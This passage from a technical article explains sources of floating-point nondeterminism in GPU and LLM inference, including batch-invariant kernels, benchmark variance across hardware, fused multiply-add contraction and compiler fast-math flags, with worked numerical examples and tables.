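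Such differences can exceed the tolerance. In one demonstration, the lab multiplied a single row by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including that one, by the same matrix. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669. The correct outputs are all below about 1.7 million in magnitude, so KernelBench's FP32 tolerance allows a difference of at most about 170. PyTorch's multiplication would therefore fail the check when compared with itself. The inputs run evenly from −1,000 to 1,000, which makes large positive and negative products nearly cancel. With random test inputs, the products rarely cancel so closely.

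The lab then gave Qwen3-235B, a 235-billion-parameter model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) and so should produce the same text every time. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

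A batch-invariant kernel avoids this by adding the numbers for each request in the same order at every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled one configuration and used it for all shapes, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, is harder because its sums grow with the length of the text, and leaving them unsplit can make the GPU very slow when it serves few users.

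The usual method divides the stored tokens into as many equal parts as the GPU needs to stay busy. It might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four parts of 250 at one moment and two parts of 500 at another. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts. With a size of 256, it always divides those 1,000 tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232, so the order of additions stays the same.

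With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 responses took 42 seconds instead of 26. The lab had put little effort into optimisation, so a faster time is probably possible. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, built on the same approach.

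### Effects on benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such differences affect evaluation by testing four language models with greedy decoding under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 points in FP16 and zero in FP32.

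The 9.15-point standard deviation is the largest among the models and benchmarks, and it corresponds to fewer than three answers because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points, which is still enough to reverse the ranking of two models with close scores.

Outputs changed far more often than scores did. Veit, citing Yuan and colleagues, reports that outputs diverged on 96.6% of examples in BF16, 73.0% in FP16 and 2.2% in FP32. For the same DeepSeek model on MATH500, the original paper's main text gives over 90% for BF16 and 2.2% for FP32, while a table in its appendix gives 99.6% for BF16, 86.0% for FP16 and 5.8% for FP32. The exact shares are uncertain, but in every version nearly all BF16 outputs diverged and few FP32 outputs did.

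Yuan and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the order in which threads run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation and quotes their sentence as an example of it. The experiment by Yuan and colleagues nevertheless fits the lab's account. It varied the settings instead of repeating runs under the same ones, so it measured sensitivity to batches and hardware, not run-to-run differences.

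### Different GPUs

Even a batch-invariant kernel can return different bits on another type of GPU. Libraries such as NVIDIA's choose among many variants of a kernel depending on the hardware. Some programs use an autotuner, which times several variants on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran one such search on NVIDIA's A100, L40S and H100. The search picked the same configuration on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single GPU changed the configuration for one of the nine shapes, because two variants were almost equally fast and timing noise decided between them. A program that tunes itself at each start can therefore lose bitwise determinism even without atomic additions.

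Cooper and colleagues ran three language models on four benchmarks with greedy decoding. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the three GPUs. On a single type of GPU, changing the make-up of the batch altered up to 25% of outputs. One model's prompt template inserts the current date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of outputs appeared to depend on the GPU, but the prompt had also changed. The reported results use a fixed date.

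Higher precision makes such differences rarer. Yuan and colleagues' method, LayerCast, stores weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. In Cooper and colleagues' tests of LayerCast, at most 0.51% of problems diverged between GPUs. The A100 and L40S still produced different bits in all seven test multiplications, but the results differed by at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ relative to the scale of the output, so an ordinary closeness test would accept both GPUs' results.

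Cooper and colleagues' alternative, ReproFuse, fixes the order of additions. It avoids tensor cores, whose rounding differs between generations, and uses ordinary FP32 instructions that give the same bits on every GPU. It chooses its configuration from the matrix shapes alone, and a second kernel adds the segments of a split-K sum in a fixed order. All seven test multiplications gave identical bits on the three GPUs. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, no text diverged. In the other, text diverged on one problem. The researchers traced this to the H100's attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace.

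Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* that it is enough to keep accumulated error below a threshold, without pursuing identical bits. They found that most kernels in a 16-bit model already calculate in FP32 internally, and that the larger errors arise when a kernel rounds its result to 16 bits for the next one. A difference in the last bit of an FP32 number can change which BF16 number it rounds to, and neighbouring BF16 numbers are 65,536 times as far apart as neighbouring FP32 numbers. In their tests on multiple-choice medical questions, answers rarely changed until the accumulated error passed the threshold.

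Cooper and colleagues found no safe threshold. In their data, reducing numerical noise tenfold reduced the number of changed tokens about tenfold, but never to zero. They counted changed tokens, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured changes in multiple-choice answers, which many changed tokens don't affect. A hospital that needs the same diagnosis code each time might therefore accept Zhu and colleagues' threshold, but an auditor who must replay a response word for word could not.

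Some differences between manufacturers also come from errors. Veit cites a study in which Wen and colleagues ran 87,840 model variants on five platforms. The outputs agreed with those of an NVIDIA H200 for 99.8% of variants on an AMD chip but only 85.9% on an Apple one. Wen and colleagues found faulty operations on every platform, so rounding order is only part of the cause.

### The price of determinism

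Making an ordinary sum deterministic adds little or no running time. Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared atomic additions of block totals with several fixed-order methods. The best fixed-order method was at most 5% slower on two NVIDIA GPUs and faster on an AMD GPU. They see no reason to use atomic additions for such sums. Determinism causes a much larger slowdown in operations like *index_add*, where many threads may need to update the same element and the program doesn't know in advance which ones.

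The best-known case where repeatable results take much more computing time is the backward pass of attention, which computes gradients, or how the loss changes with each value. In FlashAttention-3, an attention program, each thread block handles one slice of the earlier tokens and contributes to the gradients of many later ones. The default mode combines these contributions with atomic additions. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradients from identical runs differed by up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The program's deterministic mode adds the contributions in a fixed order, which reduced throughput by up to 37.9% in the paper's tests, so the backward pass took up to 1.6 times as long.

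| Workload | Fast version | Reproducible version | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sums of 4.2 million FP64 numbers, NVIDIA V100 | 6.46 ms | 6.47 ms | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| The same sums, NVIDIA GH200 | 3.02 ms | 3.16 ms | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| *index_add*, NVIDIA H100 | 12.8 µs | 161 µs | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
| Training the GraphSAGE network | 0.18 s | 0.48 s | Shanmugavelu and colleagues |
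| 1,000 language-model responses | 26 s | 42 s | Thinking Machines Lab |
| FlashAttention-3 backward pass, relative throughput | 100% | as low as 62.1% | Qiang and colleagues |

Much of the slowdown in FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode comes from poor scheduling. If all blocks start with the same part of the gradient, they have to queue. Qiang and colleagues let each block start with a different part and move on in a cycle, so the order stays fixed but the blocks seldom wait. Their schedules made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as in the existing deterministic mode. For a complete transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, the gain averaged about 5%, because computing attention gradients is only part of the work.

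*FoldAttention* (Achanta, 2026) makes a fixed order of addition unnecessary. Before the additions start, the program calculates an upper limit for the gradient and uses it to choose a common scale. Each block then rounds its contribution to a whole number on that scale. Whole numbers add exactly, so the arrival order can't matter. With a scale of 1/1,024, the three numbers from the atomic example become 2, 3 and 1,024, which add up to 1,029, or about 1.005. The real program uses a far finer scale, with about 30 bits below the limit. On an H100, its backward pass was 1.05 times as fast as the fastest nondeterministic one. If other teams can reproduce this, the 37.9% was due to one implementation rather than to determinism itself.

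### When identical bits are worth paying for

Determinism helps most with debugging. When the loss suddenly jumps during a long training run, an engineer with a deterministic program can replay the run, change one thing and see whether the jump disappears. Without determinism, the jump might have disappeared even if nothing had been changed. Qiang and colleagues report that companies increasingly train deterministically. Determinism also lets engineers check outputs without a tolerance after a code change that shouldn't affect the arithmetic, because any differing bit points to a mistake.

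Some scientific software has tests so strict that nondeterminism could make a correct program fail on one run and pass on the next. Shanmugavelu and colleagues note that some tests of CP2K, a quantum-chemistry program, use tolerances as small as 10⁻¹⁴. When they shuffled a million FP64 numbers, the sum changed by up to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

The case for determinism is weaker when comparing models. Yuan and colleagues recommend either sampling several answers per question and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. Repeated sampling also captures variation that matters to users, which a deterministic system misses by reproducing one possibly unrepresentative answer. Zhu and colleagues found that using FP32 throughout took 4.2 to 13.1 times the usual time per token. Their method, which approximates FP32 with 16-bit hardware, added 70% to 120% to the usual time.

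Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, usually with one program generating the answers and another updating the weights. The simplest form of the update assumes that both programs assign the same probability to each token. Different kernels break that assumption even when the weights are identical. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, performance collapsed partway through training when the lab ignored the mismatch. Making both programs agree bit for bit prevented the collapse, but so did a standard correction that weights each answer by the ratio of the two probabilities. The lab ran each of the three approaches only once, so the experiment shows that bitwise agreement can prevent the collapse, but not that it works better than the correction.

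## Fused multiply-add

Recompiling a kernel can change its output bits, even if they were identical on every run before. A common reason is contraction, in which a compiler replaces a multiplication and an addition with one instruction, the fused multiply-add (FMA). Contraction usually makes the program faster and slightly more accurate. It can also turn a result that should be exactly zero into a tiny negative number, which is well within a closeness test's tolerance but whose square root is NaN.

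### One rounding instead of two

An FMA computes a × b + c exactly and rounds the result once. Separate instructions round the product and then round the sum. NVIDIA's *Floating Point and IEEE 754* (2026) illustrates the difference using decimal arithmetic with five significant digits. If x is 1.0008, x² is exactly 1.00160064, and x² − 1 is exactly 0.00160064. A separate multiplication rounds x² to 1.0016, and subtracting 1 leaves 0.0016. The FMA subtracts 1 from the exact product and then rounds, which gives 0.0016006.

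The benefit is greatest when c nearly cancels the product. In NVIDIA's FP32 example, a is 1 + 2⁻²³ and c is −(1 + 2⁻²²). The exact square of a is 1 + 2⁻²² + 2⁻⁴⁶, but FP32 has too few bits to hold the last term. Separate multiply and add instructions therefore compute a² + c as 0, whereas the FMA returns the correct 2⁻⁴⁶.

The gain is smaller in a long dot product. Adding n products in sequence takes 2n − 1 roundings with separate instructions and n with FMAs. But most of the error comes from rounding the running total, which is usually much larger than any single product, and an FMA still rounds that total at every step.

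FMAs are also faster because one instruction replaces two. A kernel limited by arithmetic can run up to twice as fast, but one limited mostly by memory access gains little. *Compiling CUDA with clang*, LLVM's guide to building NVIDIA GPU programs with the Clang compiler, notes that FMAs "can be much faster" than separate instructions. IEEE 754 has included the operation since 2008. Tensor cores, as described above, round only once after adding several products.

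### x² − y² when x equals y

William Kahan, who devised compensated summation, warned in 1996 that contraction can make x·x − y·y negative when x and y are equal. A single FP32 value is enough to show how. Let x and y both be 1 + 5·2⁻¹⁴, or about 1.000305, which FP32 stores exactly. The exact square is

x² = 1 + 10·2⁻¹⁴ + 25·2⁻²⁸

FP32 numbers between 1 and 2 are 2⁻²³ apart, which is 32·2⁻²⁸. The last term, 25·2⁻²⁸, is more than half of that gap, so the square rounds up to

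p = 1 + 10·2⁻¹⁴ + 32·2⁻²⁸

The rounded square p is therefore too large by 7·2⁻²⁸, or about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. A compiler can fuse either of the expression's two products with the subtraction.

| Compiled code | Calculation | Result d | √d | 1/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fusion | p − p | 0 | 0 | +∞ |
| First product fused | x² − p | −2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | NaN | −3.8 × 10⁷ |
| Second product fused | p − y² | +2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁷ |

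When code subtracts two equal products without fusion, both have the same rounding error, and the errors cancel. An FMA removes the error from only one of the products, so the result is exactly the rounding error of one multiplication instead of zero. Some numerical libraries use FMA deliberately to obtain this error, but here it is unintended.

Neither fusion is safe for all inputs. Fusing the first product gives a negative result when the square rounds up, as it does for about half of all FP32 values, and fusing the second gives a negative result when the square rounds down.

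A closeness test on d would accept all three versions, since 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ is about 3,800 times smaller than KernelBench's absolute tolerance of 10⁻⁴ for FP32. If the kernel returned √d instead, the test would reject both fused versions on this input, because one gives NaN and the other differs from the reference by 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. But random test inputs rarely contain pairs of exactly equal numbers, so the test would probably never include such an input.

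### Identities that programmers rely on

Fusing a product can make the difference between equal expressions nonzero, though programmers often assume it is zero. For example, if a quadratic equation's coefficients a and c are both the x above and b is 2x, the equation has one real solution, −1, and its discriminant, b² − 4ac, is 0. Fusing the first product makes the computed discriminant about −10⁻⁷, so a program that checks its sign will report no real solution.

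Contraction can also break symmetry. Without fusion, a·a + b·b and b·b + a·a are identical, because the order of two terms doesn't affect their floating-point sum. If the compiler fuses the first product in each, the results can differ, as they do by 2⁻²³, the last bit, for a = 1 + 5·2⁻¹⁴ and b = 7·2⁻¹⁴. A program that compares the lengths of two mirror-image vectors might then treat one as longer.

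The same problem can occur in AI kernels. Layer normalisation, a step in many neural networks, rescales each row of numbers to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A fast kernel may compute the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, because that takes only one pass through the data.

Suppose all 128 elements of a row are 100.015625, as might happen in a blank area of an image. The mean m is exactly 100.015625, and the mean of the rounded squares is 10,003.125. The exact value of m² is about 10,003.125244, which FP32 also rounds to 10,003.125, so separate instructions give the correct variance of 0. If the compiler fuses m·m with the subtraction, the variance becomes −0.000244. Kernels usually add a small constant, such as 10⁻⁵, before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. The sum is still negative, so the whole row becomes NaN. On a row of standard normal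 numbers, the same fusion would change the variance by about one bit at most, and the kernel would pass.

An FMA can also change whether a result is infinite, or the sign of a zero:

- If x is 2 × 10¹⁹, x·x overflows in FP32, so x·x − 2 × 10³⁸ is +∞ with separate instructions. The FMA never rounds the product and returns 2 × 10³⁸.
- Separate instructions round −10⁻³⁰ × 10⁻³⁰ to −0, and adding +0 gives +0. The FMA rounds the exact sum, −10⁻⁶⁰, to −0.

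The finite result is an improvement, but no closeness test can detect the changed sign of the zero.

### Which compilers contract by default

Most compilers contract by default. Some fuse a multiplication and an addition only if both are in the same source statement, while others also fuse across statements. The table includes CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming GPUs, and HIP, AMD's counterpart.

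| Compiler | Default | How to prevent fusion |
|---|---|---|
| nvcc (NVIDIA's CUDA compiler) | Fuses | `--fmad=false` |
| Clang, for C and C++ | Fuses within a statement | `-ffp-contract=off` or a pragma |
| Clang, for CUDA | Fuses across statements and ignores pragmas | `-ffp-contract=off` |
| Clang, for HIP | Fuses across statements unless a pragma forbids it | `-ffp-contract=off` or a pragma |
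| GCC | Fuses across statements, except for C in a standards mode | `-ffp-contract=off` |
| Intel's C/C++ compiler | Fuses across statements, except under `-fp-model=strict` | `-ffp-contract=off` |
| Triton (a Python-based kernel language) | Fuses | `enable_fp_fusion=False` |

A pragma is an instruction to the compiler in the source code. LLVM's *-ffp-contract options and standard compliance* (2025), a revision of the Clang manual, documents the Clang defaults and notes that fusion across statements violates the C and C++ standards. GCC nevertheless fuses across statements by default and turns contraction off only when a programmer compiles C with an option such as `-std=c11`. Intel's compiler has a similar default (Intel, 2026).

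Avoiding fast-math flags does not prevent contraction. The nvcc flag `--use_fast_math` enables contraction, but NVIDIA's manual lists it as the default even without that flag. To protect a single calculation, a programmer can use functions such as `__fmul_rn`, which multiplies two FP32 numbers and rounds the product. NVIDIA guarantees that the compiler will not merge these functions into an FMA. If both products in x·x − y·y use `__fmul_rn`, the result is 0 whenever x equals y.

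Moving the two products into separate statements also prevents fusion in Clang's C++ mode, where the compiler may fuse only within a statement. It does not prevent fusion in GCC or in Clang's CUDA mode.

On NVIDIA GPUs, fusion can happen at a second stage. Clang first translates a kernel into PTX, an intermediate language, and NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, turns that into machine code. According to a comment in LLVM's compiler test *fp contract*, ptxas may fuse an addition that has no explicit rounding mode, so Clang writes `add.rn` ("round to nearest") instead of plain `add` when the programmer forbids fusion. Separate multiply and add instructions in the PTX won't necessarily stay separate in the machine code.

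*CrossTL* (Niketan, Shrivastva et al., 2026) compared the specifications of languages for graphics and portable GPU code and found that they also permit contraction by default. Programmers can prevent it by marking a calculation as `precise` in GLSL and HLSL, two widely used shading languages, or as `NoContraction` in SPIR-V, an intermediate language. Apple's Metal and OpenCL C provide pragmas that prevent it in a section of code. Metal's "safe" mathematics mode is only a partial opt-out, because it still allows fusion within a statement. WGSL, the shading language for web browsers, has no opt-out.

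Clang began fusing by default in version 14, and some programmers objected. In *FP contraction (FMA) on by default*, a thread on LLVM's forum, one user called the change "a horrible idea" and argued that FMA results do not comply with IEEE 754. The reply was that IEEE 754 defines both the fused and the separate operations but does not specify which one a C expression stands for. The C standard explicitly allows contraction within an expression. The reply is right about the standards, but fusing can still make x·x − x·x nonzero, which is a problem for code that needs it to be zero.

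### Why a kernel and its reference differ

A kernel's author can introduce contraction without choosing to change the arithmetic. By default, PyTorch computes x·x − y·y with three kernels: two multiply and one subtracts. The third kernel reads products that have already been rounded to FP32 and stored in memory, so the compiler cannot fuse a multiplication with the subtraction. To reduce memory traffic, an author writing a faster version will normally combine all three steps in one kernel. The source arithmetic is unchanged, but nvcc or Triton can now fuse one of the multiplications with the subtraction. When x equals y, the new kernel may therefore return a nonzero value where the PyTorch reference returns 0.

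GCC forms FMAs only if the target processor has an instruction for them, and the basic 64-bit instruction set for Intel and AMD processors doesn't include one. A reference that GCC compiles for that instruction set therefore uses separate multiply and add instructions, while nvcc fuses the same expression on a GPU. NVIDIA warns that a difference between CPU and GPU results doesn't necessarily mean the GPU is wrong. In its FP32 example above, the GPU's result is more accurate.

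Results can change even when the compiler and processor stay the same. In the blog post *-ffp-contract=fast*, kristerw (2021) explains that GCC's results can change with the optimisation level, or when an edit elsewhere in the program affects which functions the compiler inlines. Most programs are unaffected, but the changes can cause confusion in test suites that expect bit-exact results. With `-ffp-contract=off`, GCC's results are consistent on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors.

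Contraction can cause large errors in code that depends on precise rounding. *Honor pragmas with -ffp-contract=fast* (McCall, 2024) quotes a comment from Clang's source code about AMD's library of mathematical functions. When the compiler fused operations in that library without permission, tan(−10²⁰) changed from 0.8446 to −0.933. To compute the tangent of a number this large, a library must first subtract a multiple of π very accurately, and a small change in that step can alter every digit of the result. A closeness test would catch this error if it included −10²⁰ as an input, but inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution will not include a number that large.

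An engineer can check whether contraction explains a discrepancy by recompiling the kernel with fusion turned off and comparing the outputs. Leaving fusion off permanently may make the kernel slower and somewhat less accurate, so rewriting the sensitive formula is often better. For example, x² − y² can be written as (x − y)·(x + y), which has no product that feeds into an addition and so nothing to fuse. When x equals y, the first factor is exactly 0. For the variance, a kernel can subtract the mean from each element before squaring, which requires a second pass through the data but gives a sum of squares that can't be negative, with or without FMAs.

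## Fast-math flags: NaN, infinity, signed zero and subnormals

Most compilers fuse multiplications and additions by default but otherwise follow IEEE 754 unless a programmer turns on fast-math flags. Some of these flags permit less accurate arithmetic. Others let the compiler assume something about the data, such as that the program will never encounter a NaN. When the assumption holds, the program runs faster and its results hardly change. If a NaN does occur, the compiler may have deleted the code meant to handle it, and a tolerance check on ordinary inputs will not reveal the problem.

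GCC's *Options That Control Optimization* describes `-ffast-math` as shorthand for several narrower flags. GCC applies it only if the programmer requests it or chooses the optimisation level `-Ofast`. Clang has a flag of the same name that enables much the same options. In LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, each floating-point operation has its own fast-math flags. Piróg (2026), in *Fast-math flags*, sorts these into three that restrict which values may occur (no NaNs, no infinities, no signed zeros) and four that permit rewrites (reciprocal division, approximate functions, reassociation and contraction). Flushing subnormals to zero is a separate setting, but `-ffast-math` usually enables it too.

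The table gives one rewrite for each permission except contraction, with an FP32 input on which the result changes.

| Permission | Flag | Rewrite | Input | Standard result | Result after rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No NaNs | `-ffinite-math-only` | isnan(x) → false | x = NaN | true | false |
| No infinities | `-ffinite-math-only` | isinf(x) → false | x = +∞ | true | false |
| No signed zeros | `-fno-signed-zeros` | x + 0 → x | x = −0 | +0 | −0 |
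| Reciprocal division | `-freciprocal-math` | x / y → x · (1/y) | x = y = 41 | 1 | 0.99999994 |
| Approximate functions | `-fapprox-func` (Clang) | pow(x, 0.25) → √(√x) | x = −∞ | +∞ | NaN |
| Reassociation | `-fassociative-math` | (x + 2²³) − 2²³ → x | x = 2.3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Flush to zero | `-ffast-math` when linking | 1/x → 1/0 for subnormal x | x = 2⁻¹²⁷ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | +∞ |

### No NaNs and no infinities

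GCC grants these two permissions with a single flag, while Clang can also grant them separately. *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* (2021), another post by kristerw, lists rewrites that the two permissions allow. The compiler can replace x − x with 0, although the standard result is NaN if x is NaN or infinite. If it may also ignore the sign of zero, it can replace x · 0 with 0.

It can also reverse a condition. Suppose a program runs step A if x > y and step B otherwise. The compiler may instead test x ≤ y and run B if it is true and A otherwise. For ordinary numbers the two versions are equivalent. If x is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the original program runs B and the rewritten one runs A.

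The most awkward rewrite removes checks for NaN. If the compiler assumes that the program contains no NaNs, isnan(x) is always false, so it can remove the check and any code that depends on it. *Understanding fast-math*, a post on the software company Nutrient's engineering blog, points out that this breaks programs that validate their input or use NaN to mark missing data. Writing the check as x ≠ x doesn't help, because the compiler may simplify that comparison too, according to GNU's C manual. LLVM's developers debated the issue in the mailing-list thread *Should isnan be optimized out in fast-math mode?*

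The NaN check may also fail only some of the time. In *Surprising @fastmath behavior*, a thread on the Julia language forum, a user had put a calculation and its NaN check in separate functions. The check failed only when the compiler inlined both into the same parent function, because only then could it determine that the checked value came from an operation with a no-NaN promise. The user called it "a fickle bug to discover". Another user replied that this behaviour was documented.

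AI kernels often use infinities deliberately. To hide a token from attention, a kernel commonly sets the token's score to −∞, because the exponential of −∞ is 0. If every token in a row is hidden, the largest score in the row is also −∞, and subtracting it from each score gives −∞ − (−∞), which is NaN. A well-written kernel tests for this case and substitutes a finite number, but a compiler told to assume that infinities never occur may delete that test.

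### What happens when the promise is false

Under LLVM's language reference, an operation with the no-NaN permission produces a "poison value" if one of its arguments is a NaN or its result would be. Most operations on a poison value produce another one. The compiler may replace a poison value with any value of the same type, so 0/0 could return 7.

In LLVM, branching on a poison value is undefined behaviour, so the program may do anything afterwards. An ordinary *if* statement can trigger this, because a comparison such as x > y can itself carry the no-NaN permission. According to *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math*, a program that GCC compiles with these flags may execute neither branch of an *if* statement when it encounters a NaN.

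Until July 2018, LLVM had a milder rule, which required the compiler's optimisations to "retain defined behavior over NaNs" and left only the value of the result undefined. Since the change, which LLVM (2018) records in its reference, a NaN can affect much more than the number the program was calculating. If an engineer tests a kernel with this permission on a NaN and gets the right answer, another compiler version may still produce a different one from the same source code.

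### No signed zeros

Under the usual rounding rule, −0 + 0 is +0. If a compiler replaces x + 0 with x, the result when x is −0 becomes −0, so 1/(x + 0) changes from +∞ to −∞. Some programmers add 0 to turn −0 into +0, and this optimisation removes that addition.

Permission to ignore the sign of zero is less dangerous than the no-NaN promise. LLVM allows the compiler to flip the sign of a zero operand unpredictably, but a −0 does not become a poison value. Monniaux observes that many programs, including most that calculate with real numbers, would behave identically if there were only one zero. His main exception is complex arithmetic. The imaginary part of log(−1 + yi) is π if y is +0 and −π if y is −0, so flipping the sign of y changes the answer by about 6.28.

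### Division, functions and reassociation

Multiplication is faster than division, so a compiler that is allowed to use reciprocals can compute 1/y once and multiply by it instead of repeatedly dividing by y. For instance, a program scales a three-dimensional vector to length 1 by dividing each component by the length. The compiler can replace the three divisions with one division and three multiplications.

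The rewritten version rounds twice. For x = y = 41, the rounded value of 1/41 is slightly too small, and multiplying it by 41 gives 1 − 20·2⁻²⁹ before the second rounding. FP32 numbers just below 1 are 32·2⁻²⁹ apart, so the result rounds to 1 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.99999994. KernelBench's FP32 tolerance allows an error over 3,000 times as large, but a program that truncates the result to an integer gets 0 instead of 1. If x and y are both 2⁻¹³⁰, 1/y overflows and the result is infinity instead of 1.

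The permission for approximate functions covers functions such as sines, logarithms and powers. LLVM's Clang manual gives the example of replacing pow(x, 0.25) with sqrt(sqrt(x)). The two agree, apart from rounding, for positive numbers, but at −∞ the square root gives NaN and pow gives +∞. Piróg objects that the flag does not specify how approximate a function may be. The accuracy depends on the mathematical library, which may differ between the developer's computer and the user's.

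Niketan and colleagues measured the error of the sine function in Apple's Metal for inputs up to 10⁴ in magnitude. With the default fast settings, the median error was 40 times the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers, and 1% of errors exceeded 80,263 gaps. With precise functions, the median error was 0 and 1% of errors exceeded 2 gaps. For a sine just below 1, an error of 40 gaps is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, which would easily pass KernelBench's test.

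Besides reordering sums, reassociation can break code that depends on rounding. FP32 numbers between 2²³ and 2²⁴ are exactly 1 apart, so adding 2²³ to a small positive number and then subtracting it rounds the number to an integer. With reassociation, the compiler can cancel the two steps and return the number unrounded. GCC's manual warns against using its reassociation flag on the FP64 version of this code, which uses 2⁵².

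LLVM defines this permission as allowing any "algebraically equivalent transformations". Piróg calls it the most widely misused flag, citing a rewrite that replaces sin(x)/cos(x) with a call to tan(x). In another example, LLVM merged a square root and a division into one approximate operation, although only the division carried a permission. Relaxing the rules for one operation may therefore also change how LLVM compiles the operations next to it. Piróg has submitted changes to correct both rewrites.

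### Flush to zero

Flushing subnormals is a mode of the processor or of the generated code. On Intel and AMD processors, GCC and Clang normally turn it on when a programmer links a program with `-ffast-math`, by adding start-up code that changes the processor's settings. These settings apply to everything the program runs, including libraries compiled without fast-math flags. Clang leaves out the start-up code when it builds a shared library or when the programmer passes `-mno-daz-ftz`.

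Programs flush subnormals to zero for speed. *Optimizations enabled by -ffast-math* cites a penalty of about 124 clock cycles on Intel's Broadwell processors when an operation on normal numbers gives a subnormal result.

Flushing a subnormal divisor to zero can turn a finite quotient into infinity or NaN. The FP32 number x = 2⁻¹²⁷ is subnormal, but its reciprocal, 2¹²⁷, is within range. If the processor flushes x to zero, 1/x becomes infinity, and x/x becomes 0/0, which is NaN instead of 1. Clang has a setting that determines whether a flushed negative number becomes −0 or +0, so for x = −2⁻¹²⁷, 1/x can be either negative or positive infinity.

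Subnormals also guarantee that x − y is zero only if x equals y. A programmer may rely on this and check that x and y differ before calculating 1/(x − y). Let x be 1.5 · 2⁻¹²⁶ and y be 2⁻¹²⁶. Both are normal numbers and the check passes, but their difference, 2⁻¹²⁷, is subnormal, so with flushing the program divides by zero.

### What nvcc's `--use_fast_math` turns on

NVIDIA's compiler has a similarly named flag, `--use_fast_math`, that does much less. According to NVIDIA's manual, it combines four options: `--ftz=true` flushes FP32 subnormals to zero, `--prec-div=false` and `--prec-sqrt=false` allow approximate FP32 division and square roots, and `--fmad=true` allows contraction, which is already the default. The flag also replaces FP32 functions such as `sinf`, `expf` and `powf` with faster, less accurate versions.

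None of these options lets the compiler assume that NaNs or infinities don't occur, ignore the sign of zero, or reassociate operations. A check for NaN should therefore still work in a kernel compiled with this flag.

| Permission | `-ffast-math` (GCC, Clang) | `-ffp-model=fast` (Clang) | `--use_fast_math` (nvcc) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No NaNs, no infinities | Yes | No | No |
| No signed zeros | Yes | Yes | No |
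| Reciprocal or approximate division | Yes | Yes | FP32 only |
| Approximate functions | Yes | Yes | FP32 only |
| Reassociation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flush to zero | Usually, for the whole program | Usually, for the whole program | FP32 only |

The flag can still change special values. NVIDIA's fast division returns 0 if the divisor is between 2¹²⁶ and 2¹²⁸ in magnitude, so 2¹²⁷ divided by itself is 0 instead of 1. If the dividend is infinite and the divisor is in that range, the result is NaN instead of infinity.

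The middle column reflects a change made in August 2024. Until then, Clang's `-ffp-model=fast` also assumed finite values. LLVM's *[Driver] Make ffp-model=fast honor non-finite-values, introduce ffp-model=aggressive* (2024) moved the old behaviour to a new setting called "aggressive". LLVM's developers said they wanted to make the fast setting "more user friendly", given how aggressively LLVM optimises once it may ignore NaNs and infinities.

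### Four ways to write a minimum

Monniaux used four expressions for the smaller of two numbers, all equivalent in ordinary mathematics, to show how much a compiler loses by treating them as the same. In C, `x < y ? x : y` means "x if x is less than y, otherwise y".

| Expression | x = +0, y = −0 | x = −0, y = +0 | x = NaN, y = 1 | x = 1, y = NaN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `x < y ? x : y` | −0 | +0 | 1 | NaN |
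| `x <= y ? x : y` | +0 | −0 | 1 | NaN |
| `x > y ? y : x` | +0 | −0 | NaN | 1 |
| `x >= y ? y : x` | −0 | +0 | NaN | 1 |

Each row of the table is different. The two zeros compare as equal, so the choice between `<` and `<=` determines which one the expression returns. Every comparison with a NaN is false, so the expression returns the value after the colon when either operand is a NaN.

With fast-math on, GCC treated all four expressions as identical. Intel and AMD processors have a minimum instruction that returns its second operand if either operand is NaN or if both are zero. This matches the first expression exactly and, with the operands swapped, the third. Under the standard rules, the other two need a separate comparison and selection. With fast-math, the compiler can use the single instruction for all four, so the result no longer depends on which one the programmer chose.

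None of the four always returns NaN when either operand is NaN. A program that needs this behaviour must add an explicit check, but the no-NaN promise allows the compiler to delete that check.

Built-in minimum functions don't solve the problem, because languages differ in how these functions treat NaN. Niketan and colleagues found that CUDA, HIP and OpenCL return the operand that is not NaN, while GLSL and WGSL leave the value unspecified. Metal does the same as CUDA, but the result is undefined when fast math is on. Most GPU languages also let compilers assume that NaNs and infinities don't occur, even if the programmer sets no flag.

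### NVIDIA and AMD compilers on the same programs

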